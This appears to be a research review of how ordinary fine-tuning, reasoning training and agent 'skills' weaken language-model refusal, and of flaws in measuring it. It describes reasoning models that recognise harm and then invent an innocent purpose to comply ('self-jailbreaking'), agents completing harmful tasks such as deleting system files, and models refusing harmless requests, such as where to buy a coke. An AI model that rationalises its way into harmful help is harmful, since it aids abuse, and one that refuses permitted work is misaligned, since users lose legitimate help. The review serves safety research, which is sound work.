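- Science10k, science questions with reasoning and a final answer.
- ARC, multiple-choice school science questions whose answers are single letters.
- BoolQ, questions about a passage with true-or-false answers.

They used LoRA with a rank (the inner dimension of the added matrices) of 16 or 64, applied to either a few of the model's matrices or all its linear layers, which gave four settings. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and they tested the model after each epoch. The 80 runs produced 400 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved versions of a model.

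Each checkpoint responded to 1,840 safety questions from four sources, and Llama Guard 3 classified the responses as harmful or not. The evaluation also measured accuracy on the training task, except for Alpaca, and the responses' perplexity under GPT-2, as a rough check on whether they made sense.

After training on ARC or BoolQ, models often answered safety questions with a single letter or word, much as the chess-trained models answered everything with moves. Llama Guard marked many of these responses unsafe. For Qwen-3-8B, the measured harmful rate rose from 6.8% before training to 35.8% at the checkpoint with the highest ARC accuracy. One user claimed to have killed a friend and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence. The BoolQ-trained Llama-8B answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked it unsafe. The original model had said it couldn't help and then offered cleaning tips, which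 Llama Guard also marked unsafe. Both responses count equally in the harmful rate, although only the cleaning tips could help someone destroy evidence.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues think Llama Guard failed because these exchanges were unlike its training data. It scored a loss of capability as a loss of safety. But they don't conclude that a quiz-trained model is safe. They suggest putting safety questions into the format of the training task, and cite work by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) in which harmful requests in multiple-choice form bypassed refusal.

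### Results that depend on when and how researchers measure

Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the end of training, both 8B models were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen-3-4B, which began with a harmful rate of 27%, had become safer. Only Llama-1B got worse on average. A study that stopped after one epoch might therefore report a loss of safety, but a developer who wanted the best quiz or maths model would tend to choose a later checkpoint, because accuracy was usually highest after the last epoch. The researchers don't know why safety recovered.

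For the Alpaca models, which wrote ordinary prose, the team compared Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings with results from the SORRY-Bench evaluator, which checks whether a response complies with the request. SORRY-Bench is a set of 440 unsafe requests. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so Llama Guard was rating as safe some responses that the SORRY-Bench evaluator counted as compliance. For Llama-1B, the harmful rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall.

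Changing the questions could also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8k, Llama-8B's harmful rate fell well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but rose above it on 500 plainly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. Adding benchmarks doesn't necessarily provide much independent evidence. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences: strictness of refusal, truthfulness and handling of harm that depends on context.

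### Testing SafeLoRA

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a method for preserving safety during fine-tuning. It subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's weights and uses the difference to define a "safety subspace". After ordinary LoRA training, it projects the weight changes onto this subspace wherever the original and projected changes differ too much.

The team chose the most accurate checkpoint for ordinary LoRA, but for SafeLoRA it reported both the most accurate checkpoint and the one with the lowest harmful rate. Each cell below shows task accuracy followed by the harmful rate, both in per cent.

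| Model and task | Before training | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8k | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8k | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
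| Qwen-8B, ARC | 86.4 / 6.8 | 91.0 / 35.8 | 91.8 / 18.6 | 91.5 / 18.3 |

On maths, SafeLoRA halved Llama's harmful rate while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Choosing the safest checkpoint instead lost most of the model's gain from training. On science questions, SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoints were less accurate and more harmful than those from ordinary LoRA. For Qwen-8B, even its safest checkpoint was worse on both measures.

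The ARC result is hard to interpret because SafeLoRA also made responses on ARC and BoolQ more coherent. Some of the fall from 35.8% to 18.6% could come from Llama Guard classifying more coherent text.

The last column also has an advantage over the others. It shows the lowest of about 20 harmful rates across four settings and five epochs, whereas the ordinary LoRA column shows a checkpoint chosen for accuracy. Picking the lowest of 20 noisy scores would make almost any method look safer. A fairer comparison would include ordinary LoRA's safest checkpoint.

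### The same training, repeated

The same group had studied that noise directly in an earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples from each. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples, and scored the models with SORRY-Bench and its evaluator.

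For every combination of model and dataset, training substantially increased compliance with unsafe requests, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. In a study that trained each model once, a nine-point difference between two methods would look like a clear result, even though it could come from the seed alone.

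The number of test questions sets another limit on precision. Souly and colleagues calculate the margin of error for their 313 prompts, in the worst case and with 90% confidence, as

$$1.64 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{313}} \approx 0.046$$

or almost five percentage points either way. For the 440 questions in SORRY-Bench, the same formula gives about four points. This margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

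Sampling adds more variation. At a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding), a model always picks the most likely next token, while higher temperatures let it pick less likely ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral. When asked twice for a cruel message about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user the first time and wrote xenophobic abuse the second.

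The compliance label also hides differences in severity. The evaluator marked both Llama and Mistral as complying with a request for insults to use on a mother-in-law. Llama's response was a harmless remark about the economy, which Google's Perspective API scored 0.04 out of 1 for toxicity, while Mistral's was a list of abuse that scored 0.90.

To separate the effect of new data from the effect of training itself, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the questions in both datasets and then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than when they trained Llama on the original answers, so the content or format of the data seems to cause most of the change in harmfulness.

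The size of the increase is uncertain because Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to the versions released without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, part of the increase would come from base models learning to answer requests, as in the single-task experiments, rather than from a loss of refusal.

Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed level or rose with more training, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it usually fell after an early rise. The results may differ partly because the studies used different judges. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard. In the Vishnubhotla study, Llama-1B's compliance also rose during training on Alpaca. The two studies' learning rates also differed by a factor of ten.

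GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer unsafe requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. The service's log showed a safety check after training, and the team suspected that OpenAI was adding further safeguards. The result therefore applies to the whole service and is weak evidence of what fine-tuning does to the model.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. XSTest guards against this by including 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues made its 200 unsafe questions by slightly changing the safe ones, for example by asking about killing a person instead of a Python process.

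A model can look excellent on the test's unsafe questions but do badly on the safe ones, or the reverse. With its original system prompt, Llama-2-70B chat didn't fully comply with any of the unsafe questions, but it fully refused 38% of the safe ones and partially refused another 21.6%. It wouldn't say where to buy a can of coke, for instance. Mistral-7B-Instruct without a system prompt fully or partially refused fewer than 2% of the safe questions, but it fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

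Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning also requires measuring how often it refuses harmless requests. If a recipe assistant still refuses 95% of harmful requests but now also refuses half of the harmless questions about knives and raw chicken, training has changed which requests it refuses, and the 95% figure alone doesn't show this.

XSTest has become less useful for comparing new models. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. OR-Bench also has both harmless and toxic prompts. A public sample of its results, on the lab's *OR-Bench* page, is still scored by refusal phrases, but it includes the full responses so that others can regrade them.

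Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. One of the index's five evaluations is an adapted version of OR-Bench. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, giving more weight to refusal. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

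Two models can get the same combined score while making different mistakes. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their makers' own services but tests open-weight models without safety classifiers. A closed model's score can therefore depend partly on filters outside the model, a problem Fraser and colleagues also had with GPT-4o-mini.

### The minimum to report

Fraser and colleagues ask researchers to repeat their measurements and publish all training and generation settings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues add that safety scores need measures of coherence and task performance beside them. Together with the problems in judging, this means that readers can interpret a refusal result only if the study gives at least:

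- The starting model's scores on the same requests, with the same system prompt, chat format, temperature and judge.
- Separate counts of refusals, harmful responses and responses that are neither, and the refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
- The judge's version and instructions, and how often it agrees with people on the fine-tuned model's own responses. Good agreement on fluent paragraphs doesn't show that a judge can handle single letters.
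- The coherence and task accuracy of the checkpoint tested, and the rule for choosing it.
- The range of results over several training seeds, and over repeated responses if the temperature is above zero.
- Any filters or safety checks that a company's service may have added.
- Some unselected responses, since a reader can tell at a glance that "FALSE" is not a guide to destroying evidence.

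## What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusal

The first prominent evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a paper they first released in October 2023. They fine-tuned two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, for a single pass over one public dataset at a time: the instruction collections Alpaca and Dolly and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. They then gave the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses. These are the shares that GPT-4 rated highly harmful, before and after training:

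| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues kept each prompt the same before and after training, so it can't explain the rises. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more. The models gave harmful answers more consistently to some kinds of request, including those about malware and fraud.

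More passes over Alpaca did not always make the models more harmful. Qi and colleagues think overfitting probably made them worse at answering harmful requests too. This might also help explain the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in later epochs. A harmful-compliance rate depends on the model's willingness to attempt harmful requests and its competence at carrying them out, and training can change either.

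The 2023 experiment doesn't measure willingness and competence separately. Greater willingness is the likelier cause, though, because both models could already write fluent, detailed answers, and one pass over general instructions is unlikely to have taught them much about fraud. The experiment also provides little evidence about narrow training, since Alpaca and Dolly train a model to answer requests of every kind.

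### Narrower training data

Later work found that narrower training also reduces refusal, but the size of the effect varies widely. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), citing earlier studies, reports that as few as 100 harmless examples can sometimes produce the full effect.

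Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found much smaller changes. They trained eight open models on three maths datasets and counted a response as harmful if GPT-4.1 rated it at least 3 out of 5. On average, the share of harmful responses rose by about 1 percentage point after training on either of the two datasets they class as easier, and by about 5 points after GSM8K. For Qwen3-4B it rose by 9 to 12 points on all three datasets, but for OLMo2-1B it fell after the two easier ones. The average rise after GSM8K is smaller than the 9-point gap that Fraser and colleagues once found between two random seeds.

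In a control experiment, Yan and colleagues kept the text of the maths problems but replaced the solutions with answers that only copied earlier information. Training on this version lowered the harmful rate by 0.05 points, while training on the version with reasoning raised it by 5.27 points, so the maths problems alone were evidently not enough to cause the increase.

The style of reasoning also mattered. The team had a language model rewrite a set of long maths solutions in two ways. One version took mental shortcuts, such as accepting a first guess without checking it, and the other avoided them. All eight models became more harmful after training on the shortcuts, while five became less harmful after training on the more careful solutions. Mixtral-8x7B's harmful rate rose by 29 points even on the careful version. The harmful rate doesn't separate willingness from competence here either,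 but there is little reason to think that careless maths makes a model more competent at harmful tasks.

A general safety test can miss the damage that matters most to a particular business. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general benchmarks fell by only 4 points, but it refused none of the adversarial prompts about fair lending, and 96% of its responses to them used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. Writing a biased justification takes no special skill, so this looks more like a loss of restraint than a gain in competence, but the case study didn't test which it was.

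The effect also occurs in audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from single digits to as much as 87%. That highest figure comes from training on specially filtered recordings, so an ordinary collection of audio would probably cause a smaller rise.

### Agents trained on harmless tasks

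An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by clicking buttons on a website or running code. Competence matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that agrees to a harmful task may still fail partway through.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models with one pass over harmless demonstrations of either web browsing or coding. They measured useful skill on 165 web tasks from WebArena-Lite and 124 tasks in which an agent writes code to act in a simulated household. They also tested the models on harmful tasks. The 63 web tasks, set on mock sites in a new benchmark called WebDojo, included buying illegal goods and posting abuse. The 2,085 coding tasks, from RedCode-Exec, included deleting critical system files.

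Web training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's success rate on useful tasks from 2.42% to 22.42%. The share of harmful tasks the model completed rose from 23.81% to 61.90%, and the share it refused fell from 31.75% to 7.94%.

Those two harm figures can be combined to estimate how often the agent succeeded when it did not refuse. If $H$ is the share of harmful tasks completed and $R$ the share refused, then

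$$H = (1 - R) \times C$$

where $C$ is the share completed among the tasks not refused. A lower $R$ suggests greater willingness. A higher $C$ mostly suggests greater competence, although an agent that declines in unusual words, or stalls, also lowers $C$. In the table, the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model and training | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed ($H$) | Harmful tasks refused ($R$) | Completed when not refused ($C$) |
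|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 35% → 67% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 28% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 15% → 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% | 51% → 68% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% | 62% → 89% |
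| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% | 50% → 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% | 63% → 80% |

Harmful completions rose in all eight cases, but for different reasons. After training, Llama completed 62% of the harmful web tasks. It would have completed about 32% if only its refusal rate had changed, and about 46% if only its success rate on the tasks it didn't refuse had changed. So even in the paper's most prominent example, the drop in refusals may have contributed less than the gain in competence.

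GLM and Qwen refused slightly more of the harmful web tasks after training, but also completed far more of them. Before training, Qwen refused two of the 63 tasks, completed nine and failed the other 52 without a recognised refusal. Afterwards it refused eight and completed 36. It probably completed more because it had learned to use websites. Fewer refusals cannot be the reason, since refusals rose.

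In GLM's coding results, by contrast, nearly all of the increase in harm came from fewer refusals. Its success at the harmful tasks it didn't refuse barely changed, even though its success on useful tasks more than tripled. Among the closed models, Gemini lost most of its refusals, while GPT-4o-mini kept nearly all of them and still completed more harmful tasks. Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adds safeguards, which may have helped GPT-4o-mini keep refusing.

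Hahm and colleagues report two different figures for the trained Llama coding agent's success on useful tasks, 71.77% and 84.3%. The first is the same as its success before training, which would suggest that training made the agent more harmful without making it more skilled. They also report two sets of results for the trained web agent. In the second set, it completed 76.2% of harmful tasks and refused none. Both sets show changes in the same direction, but the exact sizes are uncertain.

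### Why agents refuse so little to begin with

GLM and Qwen refused only about 3% of harmful web tasks before any training, so training could not lower that rate by much. One likely reason for the low rate is that the web agents' instructions included the line "try your best not to reject user's demand". The evaluation also identified refusals by phrases such as "I can't", so it may have missed refusals worded differently.

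Refusal also tends to weaken when a model moves from chat to tools, even without fine-tuning. Gupta and Saha (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave models matched requests with and without tools. With standard tool prompts, the models took forbidden actions on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that they had refused in chat. A low refusal rate in a fine-tuned agent is therefore hard to interpret unless the original model was tested in the same setting, as Hahm and colleagues did.

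Harmless tool training can also make a model act unsafely without being asked to do anything harmful. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), such training raised the rate at which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. The experiment measured unsafe actions, not refusals, and did not test whether the model had become more willing to leak information or more capable of it.

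In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that safety was much more durable in agents. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate but risky, such as freeing up space on a full disk without deleting anything important. All four starting models did badly on safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity, so Plaut trained them to be safer, and then trained them again to be more helpful.

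After the second round, the models kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models that had only the helpfulness training. This is encouraging about caution, but it doesn't contradict the evidence on refusal, because an agent should carry out most of these requests. The design scores safety and helpfulness separately, so a more capable agent doesn't automatically look less safe. It doesn't show whether an unsafe agent knowingly took a risk or failed to notice it.

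Helpfulness and safety tended to move in opposite directions. Across all the training arrangements, differences in one accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. No arrangement produced a model that did well on both, though this was possible in principle. An agent could usually score well by gathering information and then offering the user clear options, as some models in the training data had done.

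### Training models to reason

Companies often use maths, science or coding problems to train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested such models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. The s1.1 family had trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples. The threshold for a harmful answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so fairly weak help could count.

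Many of the models identified a request as harmful and then supplied an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned, such as doing research or writing fiction. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the user does nothing to get around the model's refusal. It appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, which leaves many unexplained.

When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This is limited evidence that the models could recognize harm, because every request in the test was harmful, and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The written reasoning is more convincing, because in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases the models correctly identified the request there as harmful or illegal before complying.

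Yong and Bach then looked at the activations of s1.1-7B. Using contrasting system prompts that made the original model comply or refuse, or judge a request safe or unsafe, they found one direction that tracks whether a model is complying and another that tracks whether it perceives a request as harmful. At the end of a harmful request, before any reasoning, the compliance reading was already strongly positive in s1.1-7B but strongly negative in the original model.

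The researchers next tested the excuses themselves, using 102 cases they had labelled by hand. They measured how both readings changed after the sentence containing the excuse, then had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, and measured again.

| Sentence in the reasoning | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| With the excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
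| Rewritten without it | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The numbers have no everyday unit, but the contrast is clear. Artificially raising perceived harmfulness after an excuse also brought back refusals. This experiment comes closest of those here to isolating willingness, because it changes only one sentence and keeps the model, the request and the earlier reasoning the same. It doesn't show how much of the overall rise in harmful answers came from such sentences.

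### Does the training method matter?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that supervised training on written reasoning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 25 points on average. The rate fell by about 3 points with reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers a program could check.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. The training objective rewards correct answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Under ideal conditions, the probability of a path $r$ that the model might take in answering prompt $x$ becomes

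$$p^{*}(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\; e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting probability, $g_x(r)$ is the chance that the path earns the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths that lead to correct answers become more likely. If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to earn a reward, the share of safe responses stays the same.

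This formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for maths problems and harmful requests, which is why training on one can affect the other. The proof therefore leaves out the main way harmless training might weaken refusal, so the case for reinforcement learning depends on the experiments.

These results are encouraging but less consistent than the average suggests. The large falls in harmful responses came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that gave harmful responses to 63% of one set of test prompts before training. On the same prompts, the aligned model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning, while two other models built on it with supervised training reached 27.5% and 50.3%. On the four smaller test sets, reinforcement learning changed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

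Yong and Bach, by contrast, report high rates of harmful responses from two models trained only with reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues trained one of them, UniReason, from Qwen3-14B-Base for their maths experiments. Because it started as a base model, it is a poor test of whether training removes refusals that developers had deliberately taught. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers seems to weaken refusal less than supervised training on written reasoning, but the evidence doesn't show that it always preserves refusal.

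In Cho and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning maintained or modestly improved reasoning accuracy with little change in the harmful rate, so better maths alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model more harmful. However, the harmful rate doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt.

### More refusals in the wrong places

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The headline safety score, which is 100% minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, fell from 80% to 20%. Accuracy on a set of hard maths problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8%.

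The headline comparison takes its safety figures from models trained on a stronger model's outputs, its toxicity figures from models given supervised reasoning training, and its stereotyping figures from models trained with reinforcement learning. No single model necessarily has all the problems in the summary.

After supervised training, average toxicity rose from 17.7% to 41.9% under a neutral system prompt, and from 13.5% to 40.9% under one that prohibited toxic content. But the same kind of training also made models refuse far more harmless questions. When asked whether an everyday action was morally wrong, the original models refused 0.5% of the time and the reasoning models 82.7%. The share of correct answers fell from 59.1% to 25.7%.

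So supervised training made these models worse at deciding what to refuse, not just more willing to answer everything. Kini and colleagues' safety score doesn't separate willingness from competence. But greater competence doesn't explain their other results well, because toxic writing takes little skill and refusing a simple ethics question takes none.

### Helpful guidance without any training

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) shows how far harmful behaviour can rise without any change to the model's weights. Agents in the study received "skills", short written procedures for planning, using tools and recovering from errors. The default skills came from successful runs on harmless tasks, and none contained a harmful aim. A search system added the three most relevant skills to each prompt.

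The researchers tested five models on three benchmarks, with 316 pairs of related harmless and harmful requests. On average, skills raised success on the harmless tasks by 10.3 points. They also raised the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one prohibited action, by 10.3 points. The share of harmful tasks completed rose by 6.1 points. Skills written by experts had a similar effect.

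This looks like a simple gain in competence, and several controls support that view. The average unsafe action rate was 43.1% without any added text. It rose to 53.4% with relevant skills, barely changed with skills chosen at random (43.4%), and fell to 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. In a further test on Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step procedures from the relevant skills returned the rate to roughly its original level on two benchmarks and took it below that level on the third. The agents seem to have needed instructions that fitted the task.

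Greater ability from skills isn't the whole explanation, however, because models that gained more on harmless tasks tended to have smaller rises in unsafe actions. The correlation was about −0.6 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so the matching averages of 10.3 are a coincidence. Nemotron-30B had the largest gain on harmless tasks, 23.7 points on one benchmark, and the smallest rise in unsafe actions, 1.2 points.

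Skills may also have made agents more willing to act. In one simulated household task, an agent without a skill recognised the danger of putting a phone in a microwave and refused. With a general procedure for using household appliances, it recognised the danger but put the phone in anyway. Of 151 paired runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent took a prohibited step but was not competent enough to complete the harmful task. But an agent may need some competence to reach even the first prohibited step, and the study did not count refusals separately, so its design does not show how much willingness and competence each contributed.

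Reasoning can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Yan and colleagues compared four Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. For the 32-billion-parameter model, thinking raised maths accuracy from 12% to 43% and the harmful rate from 8% to 23%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it raised the harmful rate from 7.4% to 14.1% but hardly changed maths accuracy, which went from 41.7% to 42.1%. The increase in Qwen3-30B-A3B's harmful rate is therefore hard to attribute to competence alone, although maths accuracy is an imperfect measure of the ability to answer harmful requests.

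### Measuring willingness and competence separately

An agent that completes more harmful tasks after fine-tuning may not have lost any refusals, because the skills study shows that better instructions can produce a similar increase without changing the weights. An increase is stronger evidence of lost refusals in chatbots that could already write a detailed answer before training, and a direct count of refusals is stronger still.

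A better test would pair each harmful task with a harmless one that takes the same steps. WebDojo has 70 harmless tasks with instructions similar to its harmful ones, such as buying a legal product rather than an illegal one. But Hahm and colleagues' main comparison measured useful skill on WebArena-Lite, where the untrained Llama agent scored only 2.42%. That score is a poor measure of whether the agent could make a simple purchase on a mock website in two or three clicks.

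Suppose an agent's success at legal purchases rises from 30% to 60% after training, and its success at illegal ones rises by the same amount, with no change in refusals. Greater competence would be enough to explain both increases. But if the agent could already make 60% of the legal purchases before training and started making illegal ones only afterwards, its willingness must have changed.

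## Changing refusal in one area and measuring it in others

In the experiments described so far, refusal changed as a side effect of training for something else. Some developers want to change it deliberately, but only for one subject. A hospital might want a model to give medical advice that a general chatbot would refuse to give, but to keep refusing whatever else the chatbot would refuse. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training can be that selective. The training came close to changing refusal for only the chosen subject in one case, but nowhere near it in another.

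### Two changes, seven areas

Mushtaq and colleagues started with instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained some copies to refuse less about cybersecurity and others to refuse less about general safety, a category they assembled from four public test collections. They then measured refusals in seven areas, including the one they had targeted. These are the percentages of test prompts that each copy refused:

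| Area | Mistral, before | After cybersecurity change | After safety change | Qwen, before | After cybersecurity change | After safety change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 98 | 91 | 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
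| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35 | 24.6 | 7 |

The cybersecurity change lowered Mistral's refusal rate by 30 points on general safety but only two on bias. The safety change had a much larger effect on other areas. It lowered Mistral's cybersecurity refusals from 67% to 10%, almost as low as the 6% produced by targeting cybersecurity directly, and cut bias refusals to 39.5%.

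The contrast was sharper in Qwen, where the cybersecurity change lowered general safety refusals by only seven percentage points, while the safety change lowered cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13%. However, the team trained all of Qwen's weights for the safety change and used LoRA for the cybersecurity change, and training all the weights may account for some of the difference. Mistral is the cleaner comparison because both of its changes used LoRA.

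The safety change spread and the cybersecurity change mostly didn't, likely because the safety prompts were more varied. They came from four benchmarks and covered many kinds of harm, whereas the cybersecurity prompts came from one. The two datasets were about the same size, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. Varied examples also made refusals spread further in Yunis and colleagues' experiments. GPT-3.5 sorted the prompts, so some cybersecurity requests may also have ended up in the safety set.

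A general loss of capability doesn't explain the spread, since Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by only about one point after the safety change and Qwen's by 0.2. A second method, fine-tuning on compliant answers, produced much the same pattern in Mistral, so the result doesn't depend on one training technique.

The bias test used questions about religious groups from BBQ, which measures whether models rely on stereotypes. Answering one of these questions is a different failure from helping with a crime. In three of the areas, the original models already answered more than half of the prompts, so refusals had less room to fall.

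Refusals of harmless prompts fell too. After the safety change, Qwen's refusal rate on XSTest dropped from 51.5% to 10.5% and Mistral's from 42% to 34.5%. The starting rates are far above what Röttger and colleagues found for an earlier Mistral model on the safe questions, so they may include some of the test's unsafe ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why the two might move together. It found several directions in a model's activations that are linked to refusal. Pushing along any of them worked like a single control on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

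*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it had previously refused can also lead it to answer harmful ones.

### A partial repair

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the safety change, adding refusals from the other areas and ordinary harmless instructions with answers to the training data. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals returned to 69.5%, slightly above their original rate. Bias refusals rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, compared with 96.5% originally. Qwen's cybersecurity refusals rose from 13% to 55% and its bias refusals from 62% to 70%, but its privacy refusals didn't recover. General safety refusals stayed low in both models, as the team intended.

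The same examples worked better alongside fine-tuning on compliant answers. Mistral regained nearly all of its bias refusals, but it also refused 99% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 67% for the original model. The extra examples seem to have taught it a new boundary for what to refuse instead of restoring the old one. Qwen's MMLU score also fell from 71.7 to 63.

This kind of repair depends on knowing which areas need it. The team took its extra examples from the areas it was already measuring. A hospital that did the same would learn nothing about an area missing from both its training data and its tests.

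### Overlap inside the model

Can a developer predict the spread before training? Mushtaq and colleagues looked at the original Mistral model's activations at the end of each prompt, using 200 prompts per area. For each of the two areas they planned to change, they extracted a vector $c$, the main direction along which the activations for that area's prompts varied. They then compared it with the activations $h(x)$ for prompts $x$ from another area:

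$$\text{overlap} = \cos(c,\ h(x))$$

The cybersecurity vector was most similar to the general safety prompts. The safety vector overlapped broadly with every other area. These similarities match how training later changed refusals, including the asymmetry between areas. The measure can capture that asymmetry because it compares one area's vector with another area's raw activations.

This correlation is a thin basis for prediction, because the team had only two changes to compare and reported no coefficient. It took the measurements at layer 5 because earlier research suggested that layers around there begin to determine whether a model refuses. Toxicity also fits the correlation badly, since the safety vector overlapped with it but Mistral's toxicity refusals hardly changed.

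### Harm that nobody asked for

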